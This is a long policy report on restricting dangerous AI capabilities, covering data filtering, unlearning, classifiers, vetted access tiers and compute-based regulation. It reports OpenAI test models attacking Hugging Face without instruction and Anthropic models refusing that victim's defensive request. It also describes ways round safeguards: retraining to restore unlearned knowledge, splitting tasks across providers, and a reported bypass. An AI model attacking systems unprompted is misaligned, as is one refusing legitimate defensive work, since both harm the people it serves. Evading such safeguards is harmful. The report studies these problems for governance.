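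Shilov and colleagues therefore keep all the text but control which parameters learn from it. They reserve a small part of the model for the dangerous subject and sort the training data into three groups.

| Text | What the model does with it |
|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Changes only the reserved parameters |
| Labelled harmless | Changes only the other parameters, with the reserved ones switched off |
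| Uncertain | Trains normally, changing any parameter |

At the end of training, researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The other parameters have already been trained to work without them, so the model should lose little besides the hazardous knowledge. The method also works on hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those parameters, even if the text is in the uncertain group.

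They tested this on a model with 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The share of the unlabelled Spanish that had leaked into the rest of the model was therefore

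965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.7 percent.

With a filter, the model would have learned from all the Spanish that the filter missed. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues trained a larger model, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model with confined knowledge was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, it needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing to learn the other subjects equally well.

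These models are far smaller than the ones that worry governments. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), about 11,000 times as many as the Wikipedia model. The Wikipedia model was too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted biology text instead.

The choice of subjects limits the conclusion further. Spanish and English are easy to separate because they mostly use different words. Biology overlaps more with neighbouring subjects, but the experiment removed all of it, including what a doctor or a student would want. A useful restriction would have to remove dangerous virology and leave the virology that vaccine developers need, and nobody has yet shown that confinement can do this.

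### Unlearning and the neighbouring science

WMDP began as a test for unlearning. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024 together with a method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it reads. It adjusts the parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

|h(hazardous) − c·u|² + α·|h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)|²

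Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, h₀ for those of the original model, and u for a random direction. The developer chooses c and α. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards meaningless values, and the second keeps those for harmless text close to their original values. On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 64 percent to 31 percent, while the general knowledge score fell only from 58 percent to 57 percent.

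RMU's effect doesn't last when the model is trained further on biology. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each version needed to catch up with a model that had learned biology normally. The RMU version needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the model with confined knowledge each needed 92 million. RMU apparently hides much of the knowledge without erasing it.

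It can also damage harmless knowledge that uses the same words and ideas. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent this with geometry. The method runs harmless questions from a dual-use field through the model and finds the main directions, V, in which the activations vary. It then multiplies every change to the parameters, ΔW, by a matrix that cancels those directions:

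P = I − VVᵀ, so that ΔW·P·h = 0

for any activation h that lies entirely along them. In theory, unlearning then can't affect the model's handling of harmless questions that resemble the sample.

Ronchetti reports that the models still answered at least 99.6 percent of harmless questions. But that figure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is correct, so it doesn't show that the models kept their knowledge of the neighbouring science. The models mostly kept the hazardous knowledge, and some mainly learned to refuse. With the main version of the method, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B answered far fewer harmful requests (3.9 percent instead of 22.5), but its score on WMDP's hacking questions fell only from 49 percent to 48. IBM's Granite-4.2-3B lost about 10 points on those questions, but its general knowledge score fell by 20 points. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU,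 so it isn't clear that it is an improvement.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, test more directly whether a model can lose the harmful uses of an idea and keep the good ones. They collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 concepts, such as social engineering, encryption and chemical synthesis. They trained models on both halves, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half, and then had another model score the answers from 0 to 1:

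separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful ones.

Gradient ascent, the cruder of the two extremes, trains a model to get the harmful text wrong. On a small Qwen model it cut harmfulness to 0.07 but helpfulness to 0.08, which left the model safe but nearly useless. RMU did best on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a separation of 0.31. A copy of Llama trained only on the harmless half reached 0.62. Even a copy given ordinary training to refuse harmful requests reached 0.43, although it had the advantage of seeing example refusals.

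The gap between 0.31 and 0.62 is good evidence that keeping harmful text out works better than removing its effects later. But the evidence comes from moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation, because Kale and Harris left out concepts like bioterrorism that they considered inherently malicious. Separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method. Encryption was among the easiest concepts to separate in Llama, but with RMU it was among the hardest in the small Qwen model, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next.

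### Keeping the knowledge and restricting its use

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the opposite approach and teach the model more about the hazard. Their method, Token Inoculation, inserts a special marker before hazardous sentences during an extra round of training. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives the public the marker, so ordinary users get the refusal.

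The table compares the method with RMU and with refusal training alone on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The first two columns of results come from multiple-choice questions, and the last two from virology questions that the model had to answer in its own words.

| Version | Hazardous biology correct | General knowledge correct | Ordinary virology correct | Ordinary virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
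| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

Token Inoculation preserved more general knowledge and more virology knowledge than the other two methods. But it still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions, which is a heavy burden on students and vaccine researchers. RMU refused none, but it gave more wrong answers. Wrong answers can also be dangerous. When Lee and colleagues asked hazardous questions without answer options, 13.8 percent of RMU's responses contained usable details, compared with 6.9 percent for Token Inoculation and 45 percent for the original model.

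They also found that models which retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The link was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. If it holds for larger models, filtering out knowledge of a hazard may also make a model worse at recognising requests for that knowledge.

The method protects only models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone who obtained the parameters would also have the hazardous knowledge, so Lee and colleagues don't recommend the method by itself for open-weight models. But it could let a company give vetted virologists fuller answers from the same model.

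### Facts that come back

A user can supply a missing fact along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked against supplied text combined with retraining.

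The 2025 paper played this down on the grounds that anyone who had the right documents could read them without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) now considers that a mistake. Models can now carry out long tasks and greatly speed up the work of someone who already understands the subject. O'Brien, who can program, still gets "tremendous" help from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock.

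O'Brien also concluded that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that the paper made filtering look more effective than it is. Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, said that a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). That claim was too strong even at the time, since the filtered models learned some of the hazardous biology when trained further. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so its safeguards also have to withstand future methods and cheaper future computers.

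A capable model might also work out a missing fact from general knowledge. In the discussion of O'Brien's work, one reader objected that a model would do this with the same reasoning that makes it useful, so a developer could prevent it only by weakening the model's knowledge of science or its ability to solve problems. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this.

Claude's attack on the signature method HAWK suggests that a model can work out dangerous mathematics that was missing from its training data. No filter could have removed that attack from the data, because nobody had discovered it before. Biology offers more protection, because if a model guesses how to alter a virus, someone still has to test the guess in a laboratory.

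### Which hazards suit removal?

Skills are the least promising kind of knowledge to keep out of a model. In October 2026 Moonshot removed data about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want an open-weight release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

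Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. That skill probably explains much of the remaining hacking ability, because programmers also have to find flaws in code. The filter may also have been applied too late. According to Maier, the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it may have kept much of what the base had learned about hacking. A filter that covered all of the training might do better, but it would still have to leave in the programming material.

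Removal suits hazardous facts that few people need, that a model can't easily work out and that are hard to find elsewhere. Detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous come closest to meeting these conditions. But some of those methods are public, such as those in the H5N1 papers of 2012. Removing them from a model therefore does little to stop an expert who knows what to look for, though it does more to stop a novice who might otherwise rely on the model to explain which facts matter.

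How much legitimate users lose from filtering also depends on what the model is for. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models for specific public-sector tasks need training on "everything in the world". A model that processes tax returns doesn't need any virology, so its users would lose nothing from a strict filter. A general model also serves doctors and vaccine researchers, so its developer has to filter more carefully or give those users another version.

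The best method also depends on how the developer releases the model. Filtering is the strongest choice for open-weight models, because it has lasted longest under retraining and costs little. Its main practical drawback is that the developer has to train the model again after learning of a new hazard. Unlearning is quicker but so easy to reverse that it makes more sense for a model the company runs itself, where users can't change the parameters. Such a company can also leave a dangerous skill in the model and restrict who may use it, which is a more realistic way to limit hacking than removing the skill.

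## Can one AI model serve some users and refuse others?

Anthropic offers Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards restrict what it will do in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has some of those safeguards removed, and people have to apply to use it. Because both have dangerous capabilities, Anthropic has to separate harmful from beneficial uses by what people ask for and who they are.

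### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Whether a model refuses depends on what it can infer from the conversation, so a user who invents a respectable purpose may still get an answer. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model. Flagged requests went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually got a worse answer instead of none. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough.

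Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Later that month, a reported bypass led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

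### Rare malice and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier stops far more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The classifier would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests and about 10 malicious ones.

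Malicious requests stopped = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Legitimate requests stopped = 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Only about 1 percent of the requests it stops are malicious. To raise that share to 50 percent, the company would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about 0.001 percent of legitimate requests.

False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, so even a low overall rate can disrupt that work. A rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 false alarms in a million legitimate requests. If all 1,000 came from a group of 10,000 requests about software flaws or viruses, researchers in those fields would have one request in ten refused. If the false alarms were independent, a job that took 20 such requests would run without interruption only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰).

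According to Anthropic's early count, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions. Most of those sessions probably belonged to legitimate users, since few customers are likely to be criminals.

### The same question from attacker and defender

Cybersecurity is the hardest case because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusals from the security company Irregular, suggests using other clues to tell them apart. Basic techniques are in textbooks, so refusing to explain them achieves little. Expert techniques interest fewer people, most of whom work for known organisations that could prove who they are. A company might also refuse to write code that exploits a newly published flaw until most owners of affected systems have had time to fix it. That would slow attackers while the flaw is most dangerous, but it would also hinder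 defenders when they most need to test their systems.

In July 2026, AI models' refusals hindered the victim of an attack and did nothing to stop the attack itself. Models that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human instruction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, and it turned to an open Chinese model.

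OpenAI's next model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of inappropriate requests in one cybersecurity test, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The test didn't measure how often Astra refuses defenders. Forlini notes that the model might mistake a request to find and repair a flaw for an attack.

### The access programmes in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now refuse fewer requests from vetted users. The table combines the rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

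| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on systems, writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic: Specialized | A few organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
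| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and special cybersecurity models |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams also need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or an edited test report, and their employers must run background checks. The US government helps review applicants for the Specialized tier. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

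All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos, so an independent researcher can now use the company's strongest model for defensive work. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to an early version of Mythos, while OpenAI was opening its tools more widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The companies' positions have since partly reversed, as an individual with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gets no reduction in refusals on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

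Biologists apply for Mythos through a separate life sciences programme. In June, Anthropic announced that it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users but keep the cybersecurity ones. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would get help with viruses but not with hacking.

*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of how much the tiers differ. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each.

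| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the model also completed 34 attempts with no safeguards. The company can evidently give different users very different versions of one model. The 46 blocks under Defense Access are not false alarms, since that tier isn't meant for attacks. The test doesn't show how often the safeguards stop ordinary defensive work.

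Both companies prepare users for safeguards that block work they should allow. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some wrongful blocks, and OpenAI says some safeguards can still apply even with Daybreak Red. Because of high demand, Anthropic's Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude on a client's systems, and OpenAI doesn't allow members to use Daybreak for customers.

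A developer can also control what the user receives. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a service in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This lets many more defenders benefit from the model, but a list of flaws would also help an attacker who submitted code that other people use.

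### The argument for checking users

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, by Evžen Wybitul, argues for such programmes in general. Wybitul proposes that a company refuse ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock particular categories by proving who they are. For moderate risks, an identity check would be enough, and it costs less than $2 per user. For high risks, the company could ask for an existing certificate, such as official permission to handle dangerous pathogens.

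If a company already refuses a request, offering an identity check can only help legitimate users, who can either prove who they are or accept the refusal. In the earlier example, suppose that users pass the check for 95 percent of the legitimate requests the classifier flags and 10 percent of the malicious ones it flags. The company would then refuse about 50 legitimate requests instead of 1,000, and would still stop 8.9 of the 10 malicious ones.

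Checking credentials before answering requests that companies now answer freely would burden users, but Wybitul argues that in biology the burden would be small. Even if every question related to pathogens required a check, only 0.85 percent of requests to Claude would be affected. For comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of requests. Attackers could no longer get around the restriction by breaking a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, because the parts would require credentials too.

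The estimate comes from a keyword search of conversation topics on Claude's free and Pro plans, so it leaves out the drug companies and laboratories that use business plans. But having to prove their identity once hinders a virologist much less than repeated refusals from the model. The proposal is strongest in biology, where many people who need the riskiest information already hold a certificate.

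### Stolen accounts, split tasks and open models

An attacker who can't pass the check can steal or borrow an account from someone who has. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) would give the fullest access to firms such as makers of operating systems, partly because their strong security makes theft less likely, but notes that these firms are also valuable targets for governments. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, and attackers took over one account in a thousand each year, they would gain 15 accounts a year. The results for Red Team Access suggest how useful even one could be.

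Companies can reduce this risk by monitoring approved users. Anthropic normally keeps their data for this purpose and can withdraw access, which no one can do with a stolen copy of a model. However, some organisations are exempt from data retention, so misuse there would be harder to trace.

Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts remains easier in cybersecurity than in biology. Irregular points out that a port scanner, which looks for ways into a computer, is a loop combined with code that opens a connection. A company that required credentials before helping with either part would have to vet nearly every programmer. An attacker can also send the parts to different companies, so that none of them sees the whole task.

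Checks also favour people with recognised employers. Wybitul concedes that some countries don't issue the certificates a company might require, and suggests manual approval for researchers there. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects more broadly that giving a few people the full model and everyone else a restricted one concentrates power in the companies that hold it. Letting more people use the full model weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the companies still decide who qualifies.

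None of these checks apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without an account. That helped Hugging Face, but it would help an attacker just as much. In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that within 12 months many developers would be able to match the best models of the time. If that is right, restricting access to a model's skills mainly gives defenders a head start.

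Defenders have used that time to find many flaws. The Hacker News reports that organisations with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. That number overstates the protection, since a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix, and many of the flaws may never have been useful to attackers. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners, though early fixes could partly explain why so few were exploited.

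### Punishing harmful uses instead

Patel would rather that governments "ban specific destructive end uses", such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a person carried them out. He compares AI to industrialisation, which produced bombers and chemical weapons along with many useful things. Free societies restricted the weapons without giving the government control of every factory. Jeremy Howard, a programmer quoted in Willison (2024), similarly wants rules for risky applications such as health care and criminal justice. He fears that if the makers of general-purpose models were liable for their misuse, only large companies with legal teams could afford to build them.

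Patel worries mainly that governments would abuse the power to regulate models. Officials could call a model a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance, or call it manipulative because it criticised their policies. A law against breaking into computers is harder to abuse this way, because a prosecutor has to show that a break-in happened. Such a law also doesn't burden researchers who study flaws. It is compatible with voluntary access programmes, and Patel likes the idea of companies setting different rules for their models and letting users choose among them.

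Punishment comes after the damage, which a court can sometimes repair after a fraud but not after a pandemic. It also deters only people the police can identify and reach, and many hackers work from countries that won't hand them over. Anderljung and Hazell accept earlier restrictions where the harm is severe. They also suggest that a company could reduce access for users who repeatedly produce inappropriate material, and the company could do this sooner than a court could act.

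A ban on harmful uses also assumes that a person chose to do harm. No one told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that the company didn't know about the attack until a week later. A law could hold the developer responsible, but the developer could comply only by changing how it builds, tests and contains its models.

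## Can limits on computing power or on named models do the job?

A company can vet users only for models it runs itself, and it decides who passes. Governments can regulate the models instead. European and American legislators have put extra duties on developers of models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department named two of Anthropic's models and ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

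### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of language models usually estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, so a regulator can apply a limit on computing power before the model exists, while tests of what the model can do have to wait.

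Large training runs also need a lot of equipment. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips 90 days and draw around 45 megawatts.

| Law | Operations | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
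| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with most incident reports due within 72 hours |

METR's *Notes*, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, list an Illinois measure, SB 315, alongside these three.

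None of these laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold. The developer of a large but harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing, but can still sell it. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the European law also lets a developer argue that a model above it poses no special risk, and lets the Commission bring a model below it under the same rules.

### How fast a threshold decays

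Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The time until a threshold lets through models that would once have needed ten times as much is

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years.

Once the same result takes a tenth as many operations, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow what took 10²⁷ when the law passed. By the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, a fixed encryption key took about five years to weaken by the same factor of ten.

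*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a set level of performance has actually fallen. Epoch AI found that it halved about every eight months, which means a tenfold drop takes 27 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a drop of about threefold a year, or tenfold in 25 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025, or tenfold in 20 months.

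Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

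That figure can't simply replace the threefold rate, because a developer can lower loss with more computing as well as with better methods. If the old slope came from threefold yearly gains in efficiency and the new one from efficiency alone, the gains would now be 3^7.1, or about 2,400-fold a year, which is not believable.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model released around the time of the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide, at roughly 0.045 a year, or about twice the earlier pace. If efficiency gains doubled in the same way, the yearly fall would be ninefold (3²), and a threshold would let through ten times as much after just over a year. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that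 a legislature can't count on even two years before that happens.

There is also direct evidence that the American threshold is too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the state of the art. California's law also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so it may still cover some of them.

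The European threshold is low enough to cover more of these models, but it also covers older, weaker ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, yet it is far weaker than the Claude models that fall below California's threshold. Lowering a fixed threshold therefore covers more of the capable models but also more of the weak ones, and raising it does the reverse.

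### What the count leaves out

A developer or user can get more out of a finished model by giving it more time to reason or more attempts at a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts and can check its own answers. With 50 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 percent.

None of that extra work counts as training. Claude's attack on the signature method HAWK, for example, cost about $100,000 after training was over.

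Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time developers began using more computing power to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It found no acceleration on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. That fits with much of the gain coming from the extra computing power used to run models, although Epoch AI notes that developers may not have trained models for that kind of test.

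Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, is another gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The version with 7 billion parameters became good at competition mathematics. All of its training, including the training it had before distillation, took less than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, was meant to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a larger one at a cost of more than $5 million.

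Training compute also measures general capability, not danger. The DNA model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below every threshold in the table. A 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That threshold would have applied to Evo 2 even though its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data.

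### Limiting loss instead of compute

When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. A limit on loss would not weaken as developers learned to reach the same loss with fewer operations.

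A limit on loss would miss whatever developers add after pretraining, an objection Kaplan (2026) makes for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

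Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same pattern holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed.

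Companies could also make their loss look worse on purpose. A model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text terribly but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but they still think a cap would do some good alongside other measures.

### Chips and uranium

Some proposals for limiting compute treat AI chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters of chip controls argue mainly that chips are physical goods that come from a few suppliers.

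Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reply that nobody can build a bomb without special materials, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, which people can copy and use for almost anything. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China and expects Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. It adds that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance.

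These critics are right that chips leave no radioactive trace and that a trained model is easy to copy. As Hatz notes, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues in detail for chip controls, concedes both points. But even a temporary bottleneck can be useful. Training the strongest models still takes thousands of advanced chips, and AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can buy time.

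A more basic difference is that enrichment is a property of the material, while training compute measures the effort that went into a model. The closest nuclear counterpart to training compute is separative work. A better centrifuge makes separative work cheaper but doesn't reduce the amount needed, whereas better AI methods reduce the compute needed. A model also has to be trained only once, because copying it costs almost nothing.

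Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because nuclear history can show which policies won't transfer to AI. That is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying the 20 percent line.

### Compute as an early warning

Daley gives compute a more modest role. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set size. AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body compares the records with lists of chips and asks for access if they don't match. Neither country has to stop training, but each gets some warning of what the other is about to build.

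But the same records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a company trains its models. This is the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and Daley thinks it reinforces itself. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools help inspectors detect cheating, but they can make this problem worse because they also help inspectors infer secrets from the same data.

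Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from a scientist's calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals only whether a country has complied, and letting that country check what information inspectors took. Researchers have tried ways of limiting disclosure in six small tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile government. A country that expects a lasting lead in AI would also have little reason to give its rivals any warning.

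Daley thinks large training runs are visible enough to monitor for now, but that monitoring them cannot permanently replace measuring capability. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that such monitoring may not be useful for long. If leading models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a company with several hundred thousand chips could train one alongside its ordinary work. Satellite images would show the data centre but not the training run, so a warning would depend on the records that governments are reluctant to share.

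### The two models the US government named

On 2 June 2026, a White House order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

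The department didn't publish the order or a standard for choosing models. Anthropic said the concern was a reported way around its safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that officials relied on a 2018 law that lets them tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but this order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order stretched a law about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

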